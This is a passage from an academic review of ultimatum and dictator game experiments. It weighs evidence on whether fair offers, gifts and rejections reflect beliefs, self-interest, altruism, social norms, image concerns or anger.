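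Responders answered by the strategy method. After choosing an offer, about half of the proposers estimated how many out of 100 people would accept each possible offer, and the rest estimated how many would reject it.

In the model, Q is the chance that a proposer thinks an offer will succeed and U is the proposer's utility if it does. Rejection has a utility of 0, so the offer is worth:

V = Q · U

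The utility function is the Fehr and Schmidt function with extra squared terms, which let the dislike of inequality grow faster or slower than the payoff gap. Proposers make logit choices based on V. For dictators, Q is 1 whatever they give.

The researchers could not use the stated probabilities directly in their model, because the wording of the question affected the answers. Proposers reported lower chances of acceptance when asked about accepting than when asked about rejecting. For an offer of 3 euros, the estimated difference was about 22 percentage points. The wording can't have influenced the offers, because proposers made them before answering the question. The researchers therefore assumed that true beliefs lie midway between the answers to the two versions, and treated the remaining noise as reporting error. They also allowed optimists and pessimists to have different preferences,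 to avoid confusing the effects of beliefs with those of preferences.

The table compares the beliefs the model estimates with actual acceptance rates for offers up to 5.50 euros, and shows what a selfish proposer would expect to earn. The estimates are for the model's reference group, but beliefs did not vary significantly with age, education or other background characteristics.

| Offer | Actual acceptance | Believed acceptance | Expected earnings at the actual rate | Expected earnings at the believed rate |
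|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 5% | 11% | 0.5 euros | 1.1 euros |
| 1.50 euros | 16% | 31% | 1.4 euros | 2.6 euros |
| 3 euros | 32% | 42% | 2.2 euros | 2.9 euros |
| 4.50 euros | 93% | 54% | 5.1 euros | 3.0 euros |
| 5.50 euros | 92% | 59% | 4.1 euros | 2.7 euros |

A selfish proposer who knew the actual rates would clearly do best to offer 4.50 euros, but one who held the estimated beliefs would be almost indifferent between offering 3 and 4.50. A researcher who assumes that proposers' beliefs are correct can therefore explain an offer of 4.50 by self-interest alone. Self-interest is a much weaker explanation if proposers hold the beliefs they stated.

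In *Supplement to “Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population”*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) compare a model that uses proposers' stated beliefs with one that assumes every proposer knows the actual acceptance rates. The two models fit the offers of ultimatum proposers as a whole about equally well. For example, 39 percent of proposers offered 4.50 euros, and the models predict 40 and 39 percent. Two different combinations of belief and preference can therefore explain the same offers. The exception is proposers under 35. Only about 2 percent of them offered 1.50 euros, which matches the prediction of the model with stated beliefs, while the model with correct beliefs predicts 12 percent.

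The difference is much larger for the dictators, whose gifts the researchers did not use to estimate either model:

| Dictator's gift | Actual | Predicted with stated beliefs | Predicted with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 7.3% | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| 1.50 euros | 1.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| 3 euros | 10.8% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| 4.50 euros | 51.1% | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| 5.50 euros | 25.0% | 31.1% | 28.5% |
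| 7 euros or more | 4.2% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

About 8 percent of the dictators predicted with stated beliefs would have to give a different amount to match the actual gifts, compared with 63 percent of those predicted with correct beliefs. The model with correct beliefs probably fails partly because responders almost always reject an offer of 0. A proposer who knows this has no reason to offer 0, even one who would happily keep everything, so ultimatum offers reveal little about how many such people there are.

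The first model's success is also some evidence against the worry that the veto changes what proposers think is fair. The model uses preferences estimated from a game with a veto to predict choices in a game without one. Its predictions would probably have been much worse if these Dutch participants had judged fairness very differently in the two games.

Bellemare and colleagues then used the model to simulate the choices of four groups of men without jobs, divided by age (under 35 or over 54) and education (high or low). All four groups made mostly near-equal offers in the ultimatum game. As dictators, the young, highly educated men were the most selfish, which suggests that caution explains many of their ultimatum offers. The older, less educated men made near-equal offers because they strongly disliked inequality. Age made more difference than education. Since the young, highly educated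 group most resembles the students in a typical experiment, student samples probably exaggerate how much caution contributes to the usual offer.

### How far to trust stated beliefs

These estimates depend on proposers reporting roughly what they believed when they chose, but neither the Dutch participants nor the Japanese students were paid for accuracy. In the Dutch model, the offers, the question wording and the proposers' backgrounds explain some of the variation in stated beliefs. Lasting differences between people account for only 36 percent of what remains, and reporting error accounts for the rest. There is some evidence that people act on the beliefs they state. In a repeated-game experiment by Nyarko and Schotter, which Bellemare and colleagues cite, players' choices fit their stated beliefs better than beliefs the researchers inferred from earlier play.

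Proposers may also adjust their answers to justify their choices. Suppose someone thinks that 90 percent of responders would accept 2 dollars but offers 5 because they dislike being ahead. If they later claim that only 60 percent would have accepted 2, the researcher can explain the offer by self-interest alone. A selfish proposer who wanted to look generous might instead overstate how many responders would accept a low offer.

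Asking proposers about their beliefs before they choose would make such excuses harder, but it could also make them think about rejection more than they otherwise would, which is why Bellemare and colleagues asked afterwards. Inaba and colleagues have a similar concern that paying for accurate answers might lead people who usually act on intuition to think strategically.

The investment game, in which senders kept or invested 6 dollars, offers a partial check. Bellemare and colleagues used stated beliefs to estimate θ, the extra utility of investing, and found it significantly above zero (0.57, standard error 0.24). This estimate had to fall within the widest bounds on θ, because those bounds allow for every possible belief. It could have fallen outside the narrower bounds if many senders had expected less money back after investing than after keeping their 6 dollars, but no sender expected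 this.

On average, senders who kept their money thought that 48 percent of responders would return nothing after an investment, while senders who invested thought 25 percent would. These beliefs could have led to the choices, or the senders could have formed them afterwards to justify what they chose. To test this, the experimenters had about a third of all participants only observe. The observers read the same instructions and answered the same questions about beliefs, but had no choice to justify. Their beliefs did not differ significantly from the senders'. This is some evidence that the senders did not adjust their beliefs to fit their choices, but the averages could also be similar if investors overstated how much responders would return and the other senders understated it.

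### Brain activity during fair offers

Brain imaging provides evidence that does not depend on what proposers report. *Neural correlates of fair behavior in interpersonal bargaining* (2012) compares proposers' brain activity in the ultimatum and dictator games. In the ultimatum game, 28 percent of offers were fair, and these were associated with more activity in prefrontal areas, particularly regions involved in reward and in reasoning about other people's minds. In the dictator game, fair offers were associated with more activity in two parts of the cingulate cortex. The researchers conclude that fair offers come mainly from egoistic motives in the ultimatum game and mainly from altruistic motives in the dictator game.

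The same brain activity can accompany different motives. Activity in reward regions could reflect the profit a proposer hopes to make or the pleasure of treating someone fairly. A proposer might think about the responder's mind to predict a rejection, or to imagine how a low offer would feel. To infer the motive from the activity, researchers would have to know that no other motive produces it.

Inaba and colleagues describe a finding that the gap between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts is larger among people with a thicker dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with self-control. Self-control might help these people make strategic offers as proposers or resist the impulse to give as dictators. Yamagishi and colleagues favored the second explanation because people with a thicker cortex gave much less as dictators, which accounted for most of the larger gap.

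## What dictator gifts show once no one can refuse them

A dictator has no rejection to fear, but gifts may still reflect more than concern for the recipient. When experimenters change features of the game that affect neither the cost of a gift nor its value to the recipient, gifts often shrink and sometimes almost disappear.

### Gifts and the price of giving

In Engel's (2011) meta-analysis, *Dictator games*, dictators gave a stranger about 28 percent of the sum on average. Most gave something, including 17 percent who gave half and 5 percent who gave everything, while about 36 percent gave nothing.

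Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether such gifts come from stable preferences. They had 176 economics students divide tokens in eight or eleven problems. A token was worth between 1 and 4 points to each player, at 10 cents a point, so the price of giving varied. In one problem, each of 40 tokens was worth 3 points to the dictator and 1 to the recipient, so giving 1 dollar cost 3 dollars. Students passed 8 tokens on average, which gave the recipient 80 cents. When the values were reversed, they passed 12.8, which gave the recipient 3.84 dollars. Eckel (2021), in *Giving according to GARP*, a review of the experiment, compares this to how shoppers respond to prices and income.

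A student who only wanted equal payoffs would pass 30 tokens when giving was expensive and 10 when it was cheap. On average, the students passed more when giving was cheap, so at least some of them gave more because each token did the recipient more good.

Their choices were also consistent. Andreoni and Miller tested this with the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which Castillo and colleagues later applied to proposers. Only 18 students violated this or a related axiom, and three of them did so by more than a small margin. Random choices would have failed the test far more often, in 78 percent of cases with eight problems and 95 percent with eleven. About 43 percent of the students followed a simple rule exactly: 23 percent kept everything, 14 percent equalized the payoffs, and 6 percent gave each token to whoever would earn more from it.

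So most dictators choose as if they were maximizing a utility function that includes the recipient's payoff. But the test doesn't show why they value giving. A student who equalizes the payoffs in every problem because he thinks the experimenter disapproves of unequal splits would pass, and so would one who cares about equality. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something that matters to only one of them, such as who finds out about the gift.

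### Who finds out

In most dictator games, the experimenter knows what each dictator gave. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) suspected that this affects how much dictators give. Dictators may worry about seeming greedy, or think their choice will affect whether they are invited to later experiments.

The researchers therefore designed a double-blind procedure, in which neither the experimenter nor the recipient could learn what each dictator gave. A student acting as monitor handed out 14 unmarked envelopes. Twelve contained ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two contained only slips. Each dictator opened an envelope inside a large cardboard box, kept any mixture of ten bills and slips, and returned the rest, so all the returned envelopes felt equally thick. A recipient who found only paper couldn't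 tell whether the dictator had kept the money or never had any.

Two-thirds of the 36 dictators left nothing, and 84 percent left at most 1 dollar. Two left half, and one left 9 dollars. In Forsythe's 10-dollar game, which lacked this secrecy, 21 percent left nothing. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that other-regarding behavior mostly reflects people's expectations about how others will judge or treat them, rather than a private taste for equity.

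The double-blind sessions had different instructions as well as more secrecy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy. Someone who receives elaborate assurances that nobody will know what they gave may infer that the experimenter expects them to keep the money. In that case, the procedure would replace one experimenter effect with another. Bolton, Katok and Zwick found no effect of experimenter observation in their dictator games, and suspected that differences in the written instructions explained the different results.

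Dictators may also give in order to look fair to the recipient. In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (2009), Andreoni and Bernheim identified the players to each other, gave dictators 20 dollars to divide and sometimes overrode the dictator's choice at random. In one version, the override left the recipient with nothing, and the recipient could not tell whether chance or the dictator was responsible. As overrides became more likely, more dictators chose to give nothing and fewer gave half. A dictator who cared only about the recipient's payoff had no reason to react this way, since the choice had the same consequences whenever it took effect. But a dictator who wanted to appear fair had more reason to give nothing, because the recipient might attribute the outcome to chance.

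Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) note in *Hardnose the Dictator* that about 40 percent of dictators in a later experiment by Hoffman and colleagues shared money despite complete anonymity. These dictators may have cared about the recipients. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) points out that the players in the double-blind experiments were all undergraduates at the same university, so the dictators may also have felt some obligation to the recipients.

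Cherry and colleagues had dictators earn the money by answering test questions. When these dictators divided it in complete anonymity, at least 95 percent kept all of it. Earning the money changes who seems entitled to it but not how useful it is to the recipient, so the dictators who shared unearned money were probably following a rule about sharing windfalls.

### An option to take

A researcher can also keep every possible gift available and add less generous options, such as taking the other player's money. In Bardsley's (2008) *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?*, some dictators could take money from the other player as well as give it. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, extended the design with students at the University of Maryland. Both players started with 5 dollars, and the dictator received another 5. In the baseline version, dictators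 could give up to 5 dollars. In the second version they could also take 1 dollar from the recipient, and in the third they could take up to 5. The fourth version had the same options as the third, but both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

| Dictator's options | Number of dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
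| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The fall from 71 to 35 percent is hard to reconcile with any utility function that depends only on the two payoffs. Under such a function, a dictator who gives 2 dollars in the baseline version prefers that to giving nothing. With the new option, this person might prefer to take a dollar, but would still prefer giving 2 to giving nothing. In the Fehr and Schmidt model, they wouldn't take the dollar either. Someone with a β of 0.6 gives 2.50, which leaves both players with 7.50. Taking a dollar would leave them with 11 and 4, which is worth only 11 − 0.6 × 7 = 6.8 to the dictator.

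List attributes the drop to social norms. In the ordinary game, an authority figure hands a student some money and asks whether they would like to share it, so giving nothing is the most selfish option available. Once taking is possible, a dictator who gives nothing has turned down a more selfish option and can feel, or appear, reasonably decent. List acknowledges that his experiment can't identify the exact mechanism. The dictators may have wanted to look good to others or to themselves, or they may have treated the available options as a hint about what the experimenter expected. Bardsley takes the last possibility seriously and suggests that gifts in the ordinary game could be an artefact of the experiment.

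The version with earned money is clearer evidence of rule-following. Two-thirds of those dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took anything, significantly fewer than when the money was unearned. The available payoffs were the same in both versions, so these dictators seem to have respected what each player had earned. Even with unearned money, at least half of the dictators who could take 5 dollars did not take all of it. They might have had some concern for the recipient, or followed a rule against leaving someone with nothing.

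List's samples were small, but later work supports his main result. Engel's meta-analysis originally reported no significant effect of a take option. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, traced this to how Engel had coded the relevant studies and found that the option significantly reduced giving.

In a taking game, the recipient starts with the money and the dictator decides how much to take. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) analyzed 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions and found that dictators were somewhat more generous than in the ordinary game. The standardized difference was 0.26, which researchers usually regard as small. Many people evidently feel worse about taking 7 dollars out of 10 than about keeping 7 out of 10. Altruism can't explain that difference either, because the recipient ends up with 3 dollars in both cases.

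### A chance to stay ignorant

A person who cares about the recipient should want to know how their choice affects them, at least if finding out is free. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested whether dictators want to know in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. In their basic game, the dictator chose between A, which paid the dictator 6 dollars and the recipient 1, and B, which paid both players 5. About 74 percent of dictators chose B.

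In another version, dictators still knew that A would pay them 6 dollars and B would pay them 5. But the recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the original ones, 1 from A and 5 from B, or the reverse. Dictators could click a button to find out which, for free. About 44 percent didn't click. When the payoffs were the original ones, fewer than 40 percent of dictators chose B.

Altruism can't account for this drop. Take a linear altruist, who values a dollar for the recipient at λ. In the basic game, A is worth 6 + λ and B is worth 5 + 5λ, so the altruist chooses B if λ is above 0.25. In the other version, an altruist who doesn't click expects the recipient to get 3 dollars on average either way. They choose A, which is worth 6 + 3λ. If they click, they can choose B when the payoffs are the original ones and A when they are reversed. That plan is worth:

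½ × (5 + 5λ) + ½ × (6 + 5λ) = 5.5 + 5λ

This exceeds 6 + 3λ whenever λ is above 0.25, which is also the condition for choosing B in the basic game. The two thresholds also match for inequity aversion, at a β of 0.2. So everyone who chooses B in the basic game because of either preference should click the button in the other version. A selfish dictator has no reason to prefer clicking or not clicking, so the fall in fair choices is stronger evidence than the number of people who stayed ignorant.

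By not clicking, a dictator who wants to avoid appearing selfish can take the 6 dollars without knowingly hurting anyone. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, confirmed the result with a double-blind procedure and controls for other explanations. Because the experimenter could not connect choices to people, the dictators probably cared about their opinion of themselves as well as their reputation.

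### Leaving the game

Ordinary experiments also force people to decide whether to share, but outside the laboratory people can often avoid that decision. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, gave dictators 10 dollars and an option to leave. A dictator who left received 9 dollars, and the recipient got nothing and never heard about the game, according to Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2022) in *Willingness to be the recipient during the dictator game*.

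Leaving makes no sense for someone who cares only about the two payoffs. A selfish dictator would rather stay and keep all 10 dollars. An altruistic one could stay, keep the same 9 dollars as by leaving, and give the recipient the other dollar. Yet about a third of the participants left. Almost nobody did when the recipient would not learn about the game even if the dictator stayed. Those who left apparently paid a dollar to avoid disappointing the recipient or looking selfish to them.

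In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012) found that fewer people shared when they could avoid the dictator game for free. Many of those who share in a standard experiment therefore do it reluctantly. Paying people more to enter the game brought in more sharers, but mainly the ones who gave the least. An experiment that requires everyone to play thus exaggerates how much people would share if they could choose whether to play.

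Hashimoto and colleagues found a related reluctance in Japan. They asked 50 students which role they would prefer, then told all of them that they were dictators with 900 yen to divide. The ten who had preferred to be recipients gave an average of 416 yen, compared with 218 yen for the others, and agreed more strongly that they would feel bad about getting more than the recipient. A student who only wanted the recipient to do well should prefer to be the dictator, who controls the outcome. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the ten wanted to avoid responsibility or damage to their reputation. However, the question about roles was hypothetical, and ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

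### A costly norm is still a preference

Economists can reasonably answer that the gifts are still rational and real. Someone who gives up 2 dollars to comply with a norm, or to think well of themselves, values doing so more than the money. Andreoni and Miller's framework allows for this, since they expect preferences over payoffs to depend on features of the game such as anonymity and how the decision is framed. They propose studying how preferences change with these features.

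A preference for following a norm leads to different behavior from altruism. Suppose a dictator with 10 dollars feels bound to give at least 2, and breaking this rule feels as bad as losing 4 dollars. Giving 2 is worth 8 and giving nothing is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so they give 2. If they can leave quietly with 9 dollars, the rule no longer applies, and they leave because 9 is more than 8. If the experimenter instead adds an option to take money, and they now feel bound only not to take any, they keep the full 10.

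Another dictator might give the same 2 dollars because they want the recipient to have some money. This person doesn't leave, since leaving gives the recipient nothing, and keeps giving when taking becomes possible. A researcher who saw only the original gift could not tell the two dictators apart. If they mistook the first dictator's norm-following for altruism, they would predict too much generosity from that person.

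Some dictators may give because they value the recipient's payoff. Students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave more when their gifts did more good, and some dictators shared even when they were completely anonymous. But in List's experiment, the share of dictators who gave was at least half lower when they could also take a dollar from the recipient than in the baseline version. For many people, a standard dictator gift reflects what they think the situation requires more than how much they value the recipient's payoff.

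### Gifts outside the laboratory

If people give mainly because the laboratory makes sharing seem expected, they should give less when they don't know they are in an experiment. *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* (Winking and Mizer, 2013) tested this at bus stops in Las Vegas. A man who claimed to be in a hurry gave casino chips to someone waiting for a bus while another stranger stood nearby. Nobody shared the chips with that stranger, even when the man mentioned that they could. People who were told they were in an experiment did share.

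This suggests that people give much more when they know they are being studied. But giving chips to a stranger at a bus stop is odd, and some people may have kept them to avoid an awkward conversation. List thinks people follow norms outside the laboratory too, when a situation makes them feel responsible for someone, such as an old lady who needs help crossing the street. The bus stop may not have been such a situation.

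A different field experiment had the opposite result. In *From the lab to the field* (2014), Stoop used envelopes of money to create a dictator game among people who didn't know they were being studied. They were about as generous as participants in the laboratory. People can therefore be generous without knowing they are in an experiment, and the norms for a particular way of receiving money may matter more than whether they know.

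The most generous people in the laboratory could also be the most generous in everyday life, even if average generosity differs between the two. Testing this requires observing the same individuals in both settings. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, compared people's choices in several games, including the dictator game, with their responses to opportunities to help or donate in the field and with their reports of past behavior. The games predicted both poorly.

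Part of the problem may be that a single choice is a noisy measure. Whether someone donates on a given day depends on their mood, how rushed they are and how much cash they have, and one dictator gift may be nearly as erratic. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), Wang and Navarro-Martinez had people play three games on seven occasions and recorded their helpful acts over 14 days. Choices in the games were only weakly related to any single act, but they predicted helpfulness much better when the researchers combined many rounds and many acts.

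People reported these acts themselves, so those who like to appear generous may have both given more in the games and exaggerated their reports. Even if giving in the games accurately predicted these acts, the motive would remain unclear, because a person who reliably follows norms of sharing will tend to give in the laboratory and help outside it, just as an altruist would.

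## Why responders reject low offers

A responder who rejects 2 dollars out of 10 in a one-shot game gives up money and can't earn it back later. Yet *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2000) reports that responders reject offers of less than 20 percent with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, so those who reject must gain something that makes up for the lost money.

Inequity aversion, reciprocity and spite could each explain the rejection. Spite is a negative altruism weight λ, which makes the proposer's loss attractive whatever the proposer did. Anger or self-respect alone could also explain it. If accepting 2 dollars feels like putting up with an insult, the responder may refuse the money even when the proposer loses nothing.

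These motives all produce the same rejection in the ordinary game. To separate them, experimenters change who chooses the offer or what a rejection does. For a split of 8 to 2, the motives predict:

| Motive | Proposer chooses the offer | Dice choose the offer | Rejection costs each player 2 dollars | Rejection costs only the responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Rejects if α is above 1/3 | Rejects if α is above 1/3 | Accepts | Accepts |
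| Reciprocity | Rejects if taking 8 dollars from the proposer is worth more than 2 | Accepts | Rejects if taking 2 dollars from the proposer is worth more than 2 | Accepts |
| Spite | Rejects if λ is below −0.25 | Rejects if λ is below −0.25 | Rejects if λ is below −1 | Accepts |
| Anger or self-respect | Rejects if the insult outweighs 2 dollars | Accepts, if dice can't insult anyone | Rejects if the insult outweighs 2 dollars | Rejects if the insult outweighs 2 dollars |

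### Offers that nobody chose

*When social outcomes aren't fair* (Blount, 1995) was the first study to take the choice away from the proposer. It compared ordinary ultimatum offers with random offers from a computer and offers from a neutral third party. Only responders who care about the proposer's intentions should treat the three kinds of offer differently.

Fehr and Schmidt report that responders accepted substantially lower offers when a computer made them, but not when a third party did. Only the first result supports the view that responders react to the proposer's intentions. Both results are hard to interpret because the treatments differed in other ways. Responders who faced human proposers had made decisions as proposers before they knew which role would count, while those who faced the computer had not. In one treatment, the experimenters secretly made the offers themselves and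 paid the participants a flat fee.

*Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) reports a cleaner test with a different game. Two players start with 12 points each. The first can take up to 6 points from the second or give up to 6, and the experimenter triples any gift. The second player can then send points back or spend points to punish, and each point spent on punishment takes 3 from the first player. In one treatment the first player chose how much to take or give, and in the other the experimenter rolled two dice in front of each second player to decide the amount. The dice produced each choice about as often as people had made it in an earlier experiment. Second players in both treatments saw that distribution, so they had no reason to expect worse outcomes from the dice than from a person.

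Second players rewarded and punished much less when dice determined the first player's move, and 30 percent of them did neither. No second player was completely selfish when first players chose their own moves. But second players still responded slightly to moves determined by dice, so Falk and colleagues conclude that both intentions and outcomes matter. They used the strategy method in both treatments and acknowledge that this could exaggerate the effect of intentions if an unlucky roll upsets people only after it happens.

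It matters that the first players in this experiment were real people who could lose money. Responders also reject far less often when they believe they are playing against a computer, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. But that finding doesn't show whether responders reject low offers to punish the first player or to make the two people's payoffs more equal, because rejecting a computer's offer does neither.

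### What else the proposer could have offered

Even when a person chooses the offer, the responder may judge it by what else the proposer could have offered. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003), proposers could offer a split of 8 to 2 or one alternative, which differed between games. The rejection rate for the 8 to 2 offer changed systematically with the alternative. An inequity-averse responder should treat that offer the same way every time, because accepting always gives 8 and 2 and rejecting always gives both players nothing. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) reports that responders rejected the offer more often when the proposer could have made a friendlier one.

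Falk and Fischbacher also asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that someone had divided 10 Swiss francs with them, and to rate how kind the division was on a scale from −100 to 100. Their ratings of the same 8 to 2 split depended heavily on what else the other person could have done:

| Offers the other person could make | Average rating of an offer of 2 |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 10 | −72 |
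| 2, 5 or 8 | −71 |
| 2 or 8 | −48 |
| Only 2 | −32 |
| 2 or less | −9 |

The students hardly blamed a proposer who had made the best offer available. They were also more forgiving when the only friendlier offer was 8, which would have left the proposer with 2. Apparently they didn't expect anyone to accept a large disadvantage to be kind. An offer of 2 still seemed somewhat unkind to them when the proposer had no choice.

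Falk and Fischbacher build this into a formula for how kind the proposer seems:

Kindness = ϑ · Δ

Here Δ (delta) is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, which is −6 for a split of 8 to 2. The intention factor ϑ (theta) is 1 if the proposer fully intended the outcome and lower, down to 0, if the proposer had little choice. The more negative the product of Δ and ϑ, the more the responder wants to hurt the proposer. If ϑ were always 1, only the payoffs would matter, and if it were 0 for unintended outcomes, responders would never reject an offer chosen by dice. The ratings suggest a value in between for unintended outcomes, although people gave them in answer to a hypothetical question, without giving up any money.

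Responders also consider what the proposer knows. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment in which Kagel, Kim and Moser had people bargain over 100 chips. In one treatment, a chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so dividing the money equally meant giving the responder 75 chips. Responders rejected unequal divisions much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value. An uninformed proposer might have offered the same division of money while trying to be fair.

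### Punishment that leaves the gap unchanged

Responders who react to intentions might be trying to reduce inequality, but mind it more when someone caused it on purpose. An experimenter can test this with a game in which rejecting an offer doesn't change the gap between the players. Fehr and Schmidt report an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which the proposer could offer 5 to 5 or 8 to 2. In the standard treatment, a rejection left both players with nothing. In the other treatment, a rejection took 2 from each player, so rejecting the 8 to 2 offer left the proposer with 6 and the responder with 0. In the Fehr and Schmidt model, accepting that offer is then worth 2 − 6α to the responder and rejecting it is worth −6α, so nobody should reject it.

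Responders rejected the 8 to 2 offer 56 percent of the time in the standard treatment, where a rejection cost the proposer 8 and the responder 2, and 19 percent of the time in the other treatment, where it cost each of them 2. Fehr and Schmidt infer that about a third of the rejections reflect a pure taste for punishment. The true share could be larger, because some people who would pay 2 to take 8 away from the proposer wouldn't pay 2 to take away 2. It could also be smaller, because a few of the 19 percent may have been careless, since a mistaken rejection cost the responder the same amount in both treatments.

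### Rejections that hurt only the responder

The impunity game separates all of these motives from anger and self-respect. The proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer, so rejecting an 8 to 2 split leaves the players with 8 and 0. This doesn't punish the proposer, and it widens the gap from 6 to 8. In the Bolton and Zwick experiment described earlier, responders accepted every unequal split in the last five rounds.

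*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, 2009) reports three experiments in which about 30 to 40 percent of responders rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, where a rejection doesn't reduce the proposer's payoff. That was roughly half the rate in the ultimatum game. Responders might still have meant their rejection as a message to the proposer, so the researchers added a private version in which the proposer never learned of it. The rejection rate was about the same. The researchers argue that anger and moral disgust commit people to refusing unfair treatment regardless of the immediate consequences, which preserves their integrity and, over time, gives them a reputation for not giving in.

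The experimenters could still have found out who had rejected, however. In Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, 427 students in China played impunity games under stricter anonymity. Each student took an envelope containing an offer and the money, went alone into a cubicle, and either kept the money or left it in the sealed envelope. For some of them, an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched. The 355 students who received an offer of 2 yuan out of 10 rejected it at these rates:

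| | Proposer will learn of the decision | Proposer will never learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watches | 59% | 58% |
| Nobody watches | 53% | 31% |

The rejection rate fell sharply only when neither the proposer nor an experimenter would know the responder's choice, so many rejections in the other conditions were probably meant for an audience. In that condition, 31 percent of responders still rejected the offer, and Ma and colleagues attribute those rejections to negative emotions.

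The researchers did not measure anger, so that attribution depends on ruling out other motives. The students also answered an unpaid questionnaire about every possible split. In the fully private condition, 36 percent said they would reject 2 yuan out of 10, and 24 percent said they would reject 8. An insult can't explain refusing 8 yuan, so some students may have been modest, suspicious or careless. The experimenters also told the students that the proposers were real, but there were none. Refusing a single payment of 2 yuan is also a cheap way to keep one's self-respect.

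### Anger without rejection

In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) compared the ultimatum and impunity games with real proposers and measured emotions. They recruited 156 students in Utrecht, half of them proposers and half responders. Everyone played 48 rounds with changing, anonymous partners, switching games every 12 rounds. In each round the proposer chose between an equal split and an 80–20 split.

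Only the responders knew which game they were playing. Proposers therefore made unfair offers equally often in both games, and responders had no reason to expect fairer offers in one than the other. Proposers received no feedback until the end, when they learned their total earnings, so responders could not use a rejection to teach a particular proposer a lesson or build a reputation.

Responders rejected 33.3 percent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 percent in the impunity game, even though they reported more anger about those in the impunity game. If anger led people to reject regardless of the consequences, responders should have rejected at least as many unfair offers in the impunity game. They apparently controlled their anger when rejecting would have cost them money but cost the proposer nothing.

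For four responders in each session, Buskens and colleagues also recorded activity in the brain and in the muscles used for frowning and smiling. Unfair offers produced slightly more frowning, but frowning did not predict rejection in the ultimatum game. A brain response that researchers associate with violated expectations did predict rejection, but only among responders whom a separate test had classified as prosocial. These are correlations from a small group, with only about 20 unfair offers per participant. The difference in rejection rates is much stronger evidence, because the experimenters varied which game responders played.

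Anger may well make responders want to punish the proposer, while their decision to reject depends on what the punishment would achieve. An angry responder may see no point in rejecting an offer when doing so can't hurt the proposer, as in the impunity game. In *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes*, responders rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game, but the anterior insula, a brain region often linked to negative emotion, was more active when they received and rejected unfair offers in both. Buskens and colleagues also cite evidence that responders rely less on rejection when they have another way to express their feelings.

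Experiments still differ in how often people reject offers when doing so achieves nothing. In Utrecht, such rejections were about a fifth as common as rejections in the ultimatum game, and in the 2009 experiments they were about half as common. Repetition is a more likely reason for the low rates than the wording of the instructions. A responder who faces some 20 unfair offers gives up money with every rejection, and someone who alternates between the two games can hardly overlook that rejecting is useless in one of them. Yamagishi and colleagues had suggested that Bolton and Zwick found so few rejections because Bolton and Zwick's instructions avoided the words "accept" and "reject", but rejections were also rare in Utrecht, where the instructions used those words.

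### Altruistic punishment or spite

Most rejections thus seem to be aimed at the proposer, but people can want to hurt a proposer for different reasons. Many researchers call rejection altruistic punishment, because the responder gives up money and people who meet the proposer later may be treated more fairly. A spiteful responder may only want the proposer to have less. One way to distinguish these motives is to look at how the same people behave when they have not just received a bad offer.

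If rejection is altruistic, exceptionally altruistic people should reject more often. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues tested this in *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (2016) with 16 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 28 similar people who had not. Each responded to 24 offers of 45, 30 or 20 percent of the sum, supposedly from earlier players. Donors and non-donors rejected at equal rates. After the researchers controlled for education, donors seemed slightly less inclined to reject the lowest offers, but the difference was not significant.

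Sixteen donors are too few to exclude a moderate difference. The prediction is also debatable, because a person who cares about everyone's welfare might care about the proposer's too. Such a person would reject only if they thought the lesson to the proposer was worth more than the money both players would lose.

People who reported more everyday good deeds, such as holding doors open, rejected more of the 30 percent offers. Kidney donors reported no more of these deeds than non-donors. In a separate online survey, people rated the everyday deeds and costly punishment as common and desirable, but donating a kidney to a stranger as much less so. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues therefore suggest that rejection partly reflects sensitivity to social norms. This resembles the norm-following behind many dictator gifts, except that here the norm is to punish.

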